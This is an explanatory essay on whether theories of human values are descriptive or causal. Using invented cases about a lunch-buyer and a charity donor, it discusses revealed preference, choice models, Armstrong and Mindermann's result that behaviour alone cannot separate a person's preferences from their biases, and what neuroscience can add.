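# Descriptive and causal models of human values, and how values relate to neural mechanisms

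## What does it mean to call a theory of human values descriptive or causal?

A theory of human values is an account of what people care about and how that relates to what they do. Economists build such theories from choices, psychologists from questionnaires, and neuroscientists from brain recordings. Some AI researchers want one too, because a machine acting on people's behalf would need some understanding of what they want. A descriptive theory summarises people's choices and statements compactly enough to predict new ones. A causal theory identifies what produces those choices and statements.

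In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Gordon Worley (2020) says his model of human values is both descriptive and causal. It is "descriptive of what we see", and he also uses it to look for the causal mechanism behind what people call values, in terms of "gears" at the level of neurons. "Gears" is the online rationalist community's word for interlocking parts, where the state of one constrains the state of the others. Worley posted the text on 23 March to the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act as people would want. It condenses his notes for a session at a strategy meeting a few days earlier.

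Worley uses "values" to mean the inputs that determine the outcome of a person's decision process. In this model, preferences are statistical regularities that an observer can find in the person's actions afterwards. The descriptive part of the theory covers those regularities, and the causal part tries to discover the inputs. Whether the two parts form one theory depends on what "value" refers to and on how much a theory must show to count as causal.

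### Four things called value

Worley defined values loosely as "stuff people care about", by which he meant the whole cluster of things people describe with words such as preference, taste and intention. This definition is too loose for most purposes, because researchers in different fields measure different parts of that cluster and call each of them value.

A preference is an ordering of options, such as A over B. Subjective value is a single number for how much an option is worth to the person choosing. Economists and neuroscientists infer it from choices, according to Brosch and Sander (2013) in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*. If a person picks A over B, they infer that A had the higher value for that person. Reinforcement learning theory, which studies how an agent can learn from feedback, uses a third quantity, the value of an action. *The case for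 value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a reward function, which determines what its aims are (food or safety, for example) and how much each one counts. The agent then learns how much total reward each action is likely to bring from now on, and this expected total is the action's value.

Personal values are a different kind of value. Brosch and Sander call them core values and describe them as stable beliefs about desirable ends that a person holds across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed ten that people in many cultures recognise, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. People cite these values when asked to explain their behaviour. For example, someone who often gives to charity may say they do so because they value altruism.

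An invented case shows how much these can differ. Ruth has five pounds, which she can spend on lunch from a stall or put in a tin for flood relief. She buys lunch, so she prefers lunch to giving at that moment, but her choice doesn't show how strongly. Measuring subjective value requires varying the offer. If the lunches shrink and she switches to the tin once lunch is worth less than three pounds, then giving the money away is worth about as much to her as a three-pound lunch. Her learned estimate of future reward is high because she has had forty good lunches from the stall. But the stall changed its cook yesterday and the food will make her ill, so the actual reward will be low. If a friend asks her that evening what matters most in life, she sincerely answers that helping strangers matters far more than eating well.

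Whether Ruth acted on her values at midday depends on what "human values" means. People who use the term without further comment usually mean either everything a person wants, which would include the lunch, or what she would name if someone asked for her deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect, which probably wouldn't. A causal theory of wanting has to explain how processes in Ruth's brain led to the lunch. A causal theory of her deepest values has to explain how she comes to give a particular answer, so someone must first decide whether the answer that counts is the one she gives tonight or the one she would give if she were wiser.

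### What a model of each kind claims

Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, sort theories by the problem scientists use them to solve. Scientists use a descriptive model to say what a phenomenon is. The model is a compressed record of observations, and it depends on which variables they choose to observe and how they relate them. Using one doesn't commit them to the claim that its terms name parts of the system, or that those parts produce anything.

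A causal model also describes what would happen if something outside the system changed part of it. Philosophers call such a change an intervention. It changes one variable directly and affects the rest of the system only through that variable. Older versions of this idea tied causation to the free actions of human agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action is an inadequate basis for an account of causation, and uses the more exact notion of an intervention instead. On this account, an intervention doesn't require a person, so a power cut that switches off a camera may qualify just as well as an experimenter who unplugs it.

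Describing a mechanism requires more than identifying a cause. Someone can know that a switch turns on a light, which is causal knowledge, without knowing how the wiring works. *Thinking About Mechanisms* defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Rival definitions multiplied within a decade of the earliest one, which dates from 1996, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Here, a mechanism means a set of parts and activities whose organisation lets them produce a phenomenon together.

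A level of description is a choice of terms and amount of detail for describing a system. Ruth at the stall can be described as many neurons, as a smaller number of brain regions, or as one hungry woman with beliefs and aims, and a theorist can write a model in any of these terms. Levenstein and colleagues admit that neuroscientists don't agree on a list of levels, or even on what makes something a level.

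The same formula can serve as either a descriptive or a causal model, and in work on values it often does. Sripada points out that in economists' expected utility theory, value is part of a mathematical structure that mirrors the pattern of a person's preferences. In neuroeconomics, which studies the brain during such choices, value is a quantity that the person's mind represents, and an option's place on that scale influences which option the person takes. Suppose an economist and a neuroeconomist both write "lunch 5, giving 3" for Ruth. The economist can mean only that she picks lunch, while the neuroeconomist also predicts what would happen to her choice if something lowered the 5 to a 2.

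### A donor, watched and alone

The difference matters most when circumstances change, as a second invented case shows. Ruth passes a collecting tin every working day. She gives 80% of the time when someone is watching and 20% of the time when she is alone. An investigator sits beside the tin for a hundred days, counts eighty donations, and concludes that Ruth gives with probability 0.8. This summary predicts well while he stays, but in the hundred days after he leaves, Ruth gives about twenty times. His data were sound and Ruth had not changed, but he had left his own presence out of his records because it never varied.

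Now take a model with some structure in it. Ruth has a modest concern for flood victims, which by itself leads her to give one time in five, and a concern for her reputation, which comes into play when she believes that someone can see her:

P(give) = 0.2 + 0.6 × W × R

Here W is 1 if Ruth believes someone is watching and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if she cares about her reputation and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 0.8 when the investigator is in his chair. If he is sent home, W falls to 0 and the prediction falls to 0.2, which matches what happens. The model also covers cases nobody has tried yet. A hidden camera should make no difference, because W represents what Ruth believes. A false notice saying "camera in use" should bring the prediction back to 0.8.

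A descriptive model can also predict what Ruth does when the investigator leaves. He could hide a counter in the tin and record that she gives 80% of the time when watched and 20% when alone. Those figures don't explain why the two conditions differ. If he had only ever visited on paydays, Ruth might have given more on those days because she had just been paid, not because he was there. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this distinction. P(give | watched) is the frequency of giving among the days on which someone happened to watch. P(give | do(watched)) is the frequency that would result if somebody sent an observer in, whatever the day. If reputation moves Ruth, both are 0.8. If payday moves her, the first is 0.8, but on an ordinary day the second is only 0.2. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, but sending an observer on an ordinary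 day would.

The reputation model is causal, but it could still be wrong. Perhaps a watching face reminds Ruth of the flood victims, and she would give just as often in front of a stranger who could never learn who she was. This explanation also fits every figure so far. To tell the two apart, someone has to count how often she gives in front of such a stranger.

Worley had a similar reason for wanting more than a summary of behaviour. In the comments beneath his agenda, he argued that relevant data lie further "down the stack" than behaviour. Some preferences stay hidden because nothing a person has yet done reveals them, and he hoped that studying how preferences arise could find them in advance. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the agenda for a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that this would be easier, because he could model humans much more easily than evolution, which made them.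 Worley agreed that modelling the generator is harder, and defended it as a bet that the easier methods would fail. Shah has a point in Ruth's case. The two-row table needs one hidden counter, while the reputation model needs a series of experiments, and the table is enough for somebody who only wants to know how much money to expect in the tin. The experiments are worth running if conditions are going to change in ways that the table doesn't list.

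### Neither kind says what anyone ought to value

Neither model settles whether Ruth should give more, or whether giving for reputation is worse than giving out of sympathy. Those questions belong to a normative theory in the philosopher's sense, a theory of what people ought to value. Similarly, a complete causal account of why people enjoy revenge would leave open whether they should. The online essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* warns against defining either term in its title by the other, because people use the words differently and picture different things when they hear them. Someone who disagrees with the essay about ethics can still keep the causal and normative questions separate here.

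The word "normative" has another meaning in this literature. For Levenstein and colleagues, a normative theory explains a phenomenon by its function or goal, assuming that the system is optimising something and working out what the best solution would be. Their example comes from David Redish's work on foraging rodents. The animals stayed longer at feeding sites, and accepted longer waits for food, than they would have if they were simply maximising their intake. Their behaviour was optimal once the researchers added a hidden penalty to the calculation, which later work linked to something like regret at leaving an option behind. This explains what rodents do without implying that they ought to feel regret.

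### Two questions inside one

Asking whether a theory of human values is descriptive or causal combines two questions, whether the model supports interventions and how fine-grained its parts are. Worley links the two by placing description at the level of behavior and causation at the level of neurons. That may turn out to be the right research bet, but the meanings of "descriptive" and "causal" don't require it.

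A causal model doesn't have to include neurons. Levenstein and colleagues give traffic as an example of a mechanism. How cars work, how the lights are timed and how quickly drivers react can explain how a jam forms, without any description of the drivers' brains. The reputation model of Ruth is similar. Its smallest parts are a belief and a concern, but if it is correct, it correctly predicts what happens with the notice and the hidden camera.

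A model can be entirely about neurons without being causal. Place cells are cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Levenstein and colleagues classify a theory that specifies when these cells fire as descriptive. Much of the brain imaging research on value also starts with description. In the typical experiment that Brosch and Sander describe, people in a scanner choose between objects, and researchers use the choices to work out how much each object was worth to each person. They then look for brain regions where activity rises and falls with that value. The result is a correlation. The activity might drive the choice, or it might follow from a valuation made elsewhere in the brain. Changing the region's activity might show which is true, though locating the region more precisely would not.

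Whether a model is descriptive or mechanistic can depend on what it is used to explain. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse are a textbook example of a mechanistic model, because they show how the impulse arises from the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. But the equations only describe how the membrane's permeability changes, and Levenstein and colleagues note that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves called this part "an empirical description". A theory can also contain both kinds of model. The theory of visual coding has a descriptive model of which patterns make cells in the visual cortex respond, and a mechanistic model of how the wiring from an earlier relay produces those responses.

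A theory of values can be both descriptive and causal, but a critic can fairly ask whether the two parts concern the same thing. Charlie Steiner asked roughly that in his comment on Worley's agenda. He thought Worley had changed the level of description without saying so. Physical events cause other physical events, but saying that somebody acted implies that she could have done something else, and this idea about agents has no counterpart in the physics. Steiner granted Worley's guess about the inputs, that the brain may rate most options on a single scale of good and bad. But he denied that these ratings would be what people mean by their values, since preferences, tastes and intentions belong to the description of a person. Worley conceded much of this. He replied that what happens at the higher level is meaningful, but that values are "also a neuroscience problem", because something about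 how neurons behave has to generate what people recognise as value.

Anyone can record regularities in what people choose, which is the descriptive half of "both", but Worley was still "trying to find" the gears that make up the causal half. He said that many layers of interacting systems lie between neurons and values, and that researchers did not yet know for sure which systems those were. He also noted that many models fit the same data, which makes it hard to tell whether one's own is right.

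## What can choices alone tell us about a person's values?

Choices are easy to observe, and economists have long studied what can be inferred from them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand based on what buyers purchase at given prices and incomes, without reference to any quantity of satisfaction in their heads. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because choosing A when B was also available is supposed to reveal a preference for A over B. Worley thought the approach inadequate for his purposes, partly because an observer can't infer preferences from behaviour without "normative assumptions". He was drawing on the work of Stuart Armstrong, who uses the phrase for assumptions about a person's aims or rationality that can't be learned from observation alone.

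### From choices to a utility function

A single choice is compatible with almost any preferences, but comparing choices from different menus can rule some out. Suppose Ruth, the invented lunch-buyer from the previous section, takes soup when the stall offers soup and curry. Her choices then satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference only if she never takes curry when soup is also available. If she switches to curry when the stall adds a pasty, she violates the axiom, and no fixed strict ordering of the three lunches fits both purchases.

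The weak axiom compares only two options at a time, so it doesn't always rule out cycles. Suppose Ruth picks soup over curry, curry over a pasty, and a pasty over soup, and we never see her choose among all three. No two of these choices conflict directly, but no ranking fits them all. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that forbids cycles of any length. If we also see Ruth choose among all three, the weak axiom is enough to detect the inconsistency, because any lunch she picks is one she rejected in one of the pairs.

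Choices that pass these tests yield an ordering that is complete (for any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (if soup beats curry and curry beats the pasty, soup beats the pasty). For a finite list of options, such an ordering is enough to construct a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. One such function scores each lunch by how many options it beats, so soup gets 2, curry 1 and the pasty 0.

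This recipe shows why the function adds nothing to the ordering. The numbers 900, 4 and −6 would represent it equally well, and the gap between 900 and 4 would mean nothing. As de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a utility function of this kind is only a numerical way of writing down a preference ranking. An economist who uses one may claim only that Ruth behaves as if she maximised it, and Milton Friedman thought that was enough.

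Choices among gambles give meaning to the differences between utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can represent choices among lotteries if the choices meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset by something else. Independence requires that a person's preference between two lotteries stay the same when the same third prospect is mixed into both in the same proportion. If Ruth is indifferent between curry for certain and a coin toss between soup and a pasty, then the utility of curry is exactly halfway between the utilities of soup and a pasty. The zero point and unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

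People may fail the first condition, completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and also deny that they are equally good. If she boards the plane, an observer will still record a preference for moving. Completeness fails in a different way when people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, because it is then unclear which ordering the observer should record.

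The axioms constrain choices only once the observer has decided what counts as the same option. If soup on a wet Tuesday and soup on a dry Wednesday are different goods, Ruth can never contradict herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits assigns more to an apple than to an orange. Another assigns a utility of one to that exact sequence of purchases and less to everything else. Both fit perfectly, but the second doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy next week.

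### What a 73% choice rate measures

Ruth doesn't choose the same lunch every time. Over a hundred days on which the stall offers soup (A) and curry (B), she takes soup on 73. Read strictly, she has contradicted herself again and again. The usual repair is the logit rule, which researchers in machine learning call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its utility:

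P(A) = exp(β U(A)) / [exp(β U(A)) + exp(β U(B))]

Taking logarithms of the odds gives β × [U(A) − U(B)] = ln(0.73 / 0.27), which is 0.99. If β is 1, soup is worth about one unit more than curry.

The parameter β sets how closely choice follows utility. When β is zero, Ruth picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking the better lunch approaches 100%. Her hundred lunches don't determine β, because they fit a β of 2 with a utility difference of 0.5 as well as a β of 0.1 with a difference of 10. The utility difference of "1" is therefore measured on a scale set by Ruth's own inconsistency. A colleague who also takes soup 73% of the time might care about lunch ten times as much and be ten times as distracted at the counter. If Ruth's rate drops to 62% on days when she is in a hurry, the product of β and the utility difference has halved, but we can't tell from the lunches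 which of the two changed.

The rule can still be tested. If β stays the same and Ruth also chooses curry over a pasty 73% of the time, the two differences add up to about 2, and she should choose soup over a pasty 88% of the time. A rate of 73% or 99% would count against the rule.

Even if the prediction came true, it would be only weak evidence for this particular rule over its rivals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to random-utility models, in which a person's utilities vary randomly and she takes whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. If the difference in utility between soup and curry is normally distributed, choosing soup 73% of the time implies that soup is ahead by 0.61 standard deviations on average, and the model predicts that she will choose soup over a pasty 89% of the time. The original rule predicts 88%, and distinguishing the two would take data from several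 thousand lunches.

Two of the logit rule's other assumptions matter more. The first is that the odds between soup and curry don't depend on what else is for sale. If the stall adds a second, nearly identical soup, the rule predicts that curry's share falls from 27% to 16%, although the new soup gives nobody who wanted curry a reason to switch. The second is that errors are random and worse mistakes are rarer. But people's errors often run in one direction. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted how much they would pay for goods. An analyst who fitted the logit rule to those bids would mistake the shift for a difference in how much people liked the goods.

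### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An observer who doesn't assume that Ruth is roughly rational can't learn both what she wants and how well she pursues it from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine watches a person and infers the reward function that the person is pursuing.

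Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up has three parts. A policy lists the action that the person takes in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if applying p to R yields exactly the policy that the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and how the environment responds to each action. Further observation would therefore add no information.

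In a simplified version of Ruth's case, she always gives to the flood-relief tin when someone is watching and always keeps her money when alone. Three very different accounts fit this behavior.

| Situation and action | Reward under a greedy planner | Reward under an anti-greedy planner | Reward under an indifferent planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, give | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Watched, keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
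| Alone, give | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alone, keep | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. On this account, Ruth is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, so Ruth always does what she least wants to do. The indifferent planner outputs "give when watched, keep when alone" whatever the rewards are. On this account, Ruth wants nothing, a little like an agent that has learned what to do in each situation without estimating what anything is worth.

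In general, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses an indifferent planner, which outputs that policy for every reward function. So Ruth's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the ordering of options. The other arises when the observer has seen the person in too few environments, and seeing optimal behaviour in enough others resolves it. Extra environments don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward, which also creates a problem for anyone who wants to help. Regret is the reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that,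 whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. A helper with no assumptions about Ruth's planner can't exclude that reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended pair

Most people would reject all three accounts of Ruth as contrived, but Occam's razor, the natural way to make that objection precise, doesn't rule them out. Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and preferring simple ones usually helps them choose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They show that the contrived pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

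In the simplest pair that fits Ruth, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. The instruction to do so is short, so a description of her policy is at most slightly longer than a description of that pair. Given her policy, a few more lines of code build the indifferent planner, or the reward function that gives 1 for following the policy. The description of each contrived pair is therefore longer than that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant.

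A sensible explanation of Ruth's choices pairs a reward, which describes what she wants, with a planner, which describes how she acts on it. Perhaps she mildly wants to help flood victims, wants people to think well of her and wants to keep her money, and pursues all this competently except that she overestimates how much passers-by notice. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, Ruth wants flood victims to go without help, wants people to despise her and wants to lose her money, but she reliably takes the action that serves these aims worst. Her actions are exactly the same under both explanations. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the negated pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

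These results hold for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as negating a function or finding a maximum take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann have no formal test for which languages qualify, and someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single character 0 and makes every other pair extremely long. The theorem also assumes that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. This matters less than it may seem, because an analyst can include a person's history, or a source of apparent randomness, in the description of the situation.

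Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, so that Occam's razor would favor a wrong answer over the sensible one. They argue that a sensible account has to contain a lot of detail, such as how strongly an anchor shifts a person's bids and why anchors seem to work better on chocolate than on wine. They add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one. Armstrong's later *Preferences and biases, the information argument* puts the point in terms of information, arguing that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's entire policy. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the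 best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. With invented figures, a bid of £5 might come from someone who values the chocolate at £5, or from someone who values it at £3 and has just seen a large number. The bid alone doesn't reveal how much of it reflects the person's valuation and how much reflects bias.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Any explanation contains something that isn't in the data it explains, and physicists don't conclude that the laws of nature must be more complicated than a full list of events. The sensible pair is complex, but so is Ruth's behaviour. The conjecture is true only if the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program that generates her behaviour, and that program might itself have to describe what she is after and how she goes about getting it. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, made a related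 objection that the proof in the submitted draft assumed, without justification, that the sensible pair is complex even given the policy. The referee also objected that the proof relied on a constant that might be large, in which case a vast number of pairs would count as "among the simplest". The referee found the reply on the first point convincing and raised the score. But the argument from two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't reliably distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.

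When two theories make identical predictions, it usually doesn't matter which one we use. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, and an engineer could use either. Theories about preferences are different because people want to act on the preferences themselves. A helper who believes that Ruth wants flood victims to recover and a helper who believes she wants the opposite will agree about what she does at the tin tomorrow, but will then do opposite things on her behalf.

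The disagreement can also arise in cases more realistic than anti-rational Ruth. A commenter on Armstrong's essay describes somebody who drinks coffee every morning, perhaps because they want it, or perhaps because they can't wake up without it and would rather drink less. The same person has never tried heroin, but if they did, they would behave as if they wanted it. A careless observer might conclude that avoiding heroin is a mistake. Each account of what the person "really" wants can be paired with an account of which of their actions are errors, and their behavior so far is compatible with every such pair.

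### How people manage anyway

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how this can be reconciled with their theorem, which applies to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must rely on shared assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These are the normative assumptions Worley had in mind. "Normative" here doesn't imply any judgement about what Ruth ought to value.

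In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong traces the shared assumptions to empathy. People model others using the same machinery that runs their own minds, which makes some interpretations feel obvious. He concludes that "this agent has these preferences" is a stance an interpreter takes for a purpose, not a fact about the world. It is like Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

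A commenter named Veedrac disagreed with Armstrong. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to a life of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. Temperature is similar, in that some things really are hotter than others even though a scale can run upwards or downwards and start anywhere, and no scale is favored by simplicity. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people, and that it was enough for people to have them from a human point of view. Veedrac asked whether an observer that fully understood conscious experience would also fail to find them.

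I think Veedrac would have the stronger argument in this exchange if the question were only what follows from the theorem, because the theorem's premises are about what an observer can infer from a policy.

There may be a fact about a person's preferences even though their policy doesn't determine them. Armstrong's conclusion that there is no such fact also requires assuming that nothing beyond behaviour, such as how agony feels, could make a statement about preferences true.

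People share fewer assumptions than their agreement about agony suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people break the independence condition, and found that participants disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Even the order of questions can alter what people report about their own values. Shared assumptions are less help with the coffee drinker than with excluding the Ruth who wants people to despise her.

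Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more disciplined assumption called resource rationality, on which people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for instance, reduce the need for planning, and people may overrate the chance of extreme events because they can imagine only a few possibilities and it is useful to include the extreme ones. An observer who assumes this has far fewer planners to consider and can exclude the anti-rational ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it "may avoid" the problem, which is about right. The assumption rules out planners that fit the behaviour perfectly well, so it is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, though psychologists can test it piece by piece once they grant that people are trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected to versions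 that equate human goals with evolution's.

### Speech, timing and human nature

In practice, observers also hear what Ruth says, but speech is behavior, so a complete policy already includes it. The negated planner that makes her act against her aims also makes her misreport them. To use her words as evidence, an observer has to assume something like "people are usually right about what they regret". Armstrong considers this assumption in his posts on *Normative assumptions*, and then the broader one that people's statements in general reveal their values. He notes that people lie, mislead and have biases about themselves. The assumption is still a good starting point, because an observer who believes Ruth when she says she wants the flood victims to recover will at least be right that she favors their recovery rather than opposes it.

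Reaction times can help explain why a person's choices become less consistent. In a common model of quick decisions, evidence builds up towards one option until it reaches a threshold. If Ruth cares less about the difference between soup and curry, the evidence builds more slowly, and her choices become slower and less consistent. If she is merely in a hurry, her threshold drops, and her choices become faster and less consistent. If the model is correct, timing could therefore distinguish these two explanations, which the drop from 73% to 62% could not. Timing can't show whether she likes or dislikes what she chooses, because she would take exactly as long if she disliked soup and her decisions drifted towards what she disliked.

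General knowledge of human beings can also inform judgements about a person's values. In the discussion under Worley's agenda, Rohin Shah said that he judges his friends on much more than their observed behaviour. He also uses a model of how humans work, drawn partly from evolutionary psychology and partly from imagining what he would do in their place. Worley replied that behaviour supports no such judgement without normative assumptions. The two positions are broadly compatible, because Shah was describing where his assumptions come from. Evolution alone can't supply them, because natural selection acts through what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but always chose the worst way to do it would eat as well as one that wanted to live, so selection would not favour either.

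Armstrong has suggested that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. He didn't think this would really distil the right assumptions, but he thought it would come closer than other approaches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that language models, by imitating human text, seem to pick up much of what words such as "helpful" mean. If so, they have presumably also learned many of the assumptions people make about one another, including those people disagree on.

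### What one value implies about another

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different difficulty, which is that people care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as staying healthy, rather than from any choice involving scorpions. De Font-Reaulx argues that values have a rational structure, in which people value many things because they expect them to bring about other things, and that an observer can use this structure to infer one value from another.

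His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. He writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o), what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about. To use invented figures, suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she puts her risk at 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. Her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she believes she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth nothing to her.

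The probabilities have to be about what an action would cause. Miriam may know that vaccinated people catch flu more often than others because frail people are more likely to get vaccinated. That correlation shouldn't put her off vaccination. De Font-Reaulx therefore uses Pearl's do notation for an intervention and applies it to Miriam's own beliefs about the world, to represent what she thinks would happen if she were vaccinated and everything that led up to it stayed the same.

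A bare utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. A model with that link is better at handling changes in her beliefs. If she learns that the syringe holds salt water, the model with the link predicts that she will cancel the appointment, while one that simply gives the vaccine a value of 15 predicts that she will turn up. If she cancels, that is evidence that she never wanted the vaccine for its own sake.

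The links between Miriam's values don't rule out a reward with every sign reversed, paired with a planner that always takes the worst option. Suppose she rates having flu at +100. The formula then puts the vaccine at −15, and the planner still sends her to the clinic. When she hears about the salt water, she cancels as before. Every link is intact, because a consistent set of values stays consistent when all of them are negated. An observer who already knows one of her values can use the links to infer others, but can't get that first value from the links.

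De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, to be handled with prior information about the person. When Ben picks up a tin of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that he hates anchovies will suspect a mistake. Somebody else may want to smoke only because they falsely believe that smoking is harmless. The structure shows that this desire depends on the false belief, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a helper should do about it.

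### Looking inside

Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that looking inside an agent doesn't remove the need for assumptions. He distinguishes black-box access, which gives what the agent would do in any circumstances, from white-box access, which gives its algorithm. Structured white-box access also includes labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and simplicity is often a good guide for choosing among them. But many labellings also fit the same algorithm, and Armstrong argues that simplicity is again a poor guide for choosing among those.

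Suppose a wiring diagram shows observations feeding into two modules, which both feed into a third that picks the action. An observer could call the first module beliefs and the second preferences, or the reverse, and the diagram would look the same. An observer could also draw the boundaries elsewhere, reducing "preferences" to a single connecting wire and counting everything else as part of the action selector. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

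Armstrong's remedy is to attach more requirements to labels such as "preference" and "belief". For example, new observations should change preferences more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in preference should accompany personal crises, and shouting with a red face should count as anger. With enough such requirements, perhaps only what people would recognise as a preference could satisfy them all. He thinks a few might be enough, but also that preferences, beliefs and biases might be too tangled together in the brain for even a long list to separate them.

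One commenter doubted that there has to be a module to label. Preferences might be a function of many parts of the system, which observers compute but the system itself does not. This resembles Charlie Steiner's objection to Worley that preferences belong to the description of a person and may not correspond to any of the inputs to a decision. Another commenter was more hopeful, and gave the example of a hockey match, in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who has separated what a team wants from how it plays can predict the reversal immediately, but a list of where the players usually skate will now give the wrong positions. If this separation is so useful for prediction, a machine trained to predict people might well learn it on its own.

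Interventions rule out more accounts, but not all of them. Suppose an experimenter finds a signal in Ruth's brain, raises it artificially, and sees her give more often. This rules out any account in which the signal has no effect, including one that labels it as the reward the indifferent planner ignores. But the experimenter can still describe the signal as how much Ruth wants to give, read by a mechanism that favours high values, or as how much she wants not to give, read by a mechanism that acts against what she wants. Both descriptions contain the same causal connections, so they predict the same result from every intervention on them. To call the signal wanting, the experimenter needs something else, such as Ruth's report that giving seems more appealing when the signal rises, and must assume that her report is accurate.

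## When does a model of choice explain it, and must the explanation reach neurons?

Economists had an argument for ignoring what happens inside Ruth's head. In 1953 Milton Friedman suggested that we could predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for colliding balls, judges every angle by eye and does the sums almost instantly. Nobody believes that players do this, but a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert, so he plays as if he had done the sums. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they had solved the equations for maximum profit, because firms that stray far from the solution tend to go out of business. Models like these are called as-if models. Someone who uses one is claiming only that people's behaviour matches the calculation, and Friedman held that the only test of such a model is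 whether it predicts that behaviour well enough.

Friedman's own example of falling bodies shows a drawback of this policy. The formula for a fall in a vacuum, s = ½gt², works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. Friedman thought that people learn from experience which objects fall as if there were no air, and that the list becomes part of the theory. Someone who understands air resistance can predict that the formula will fail for the feather before dropping it. Friedman knew this, but he pointed out that the fuller theory is harder to use and that the extra accuracy may not be worth the effort.

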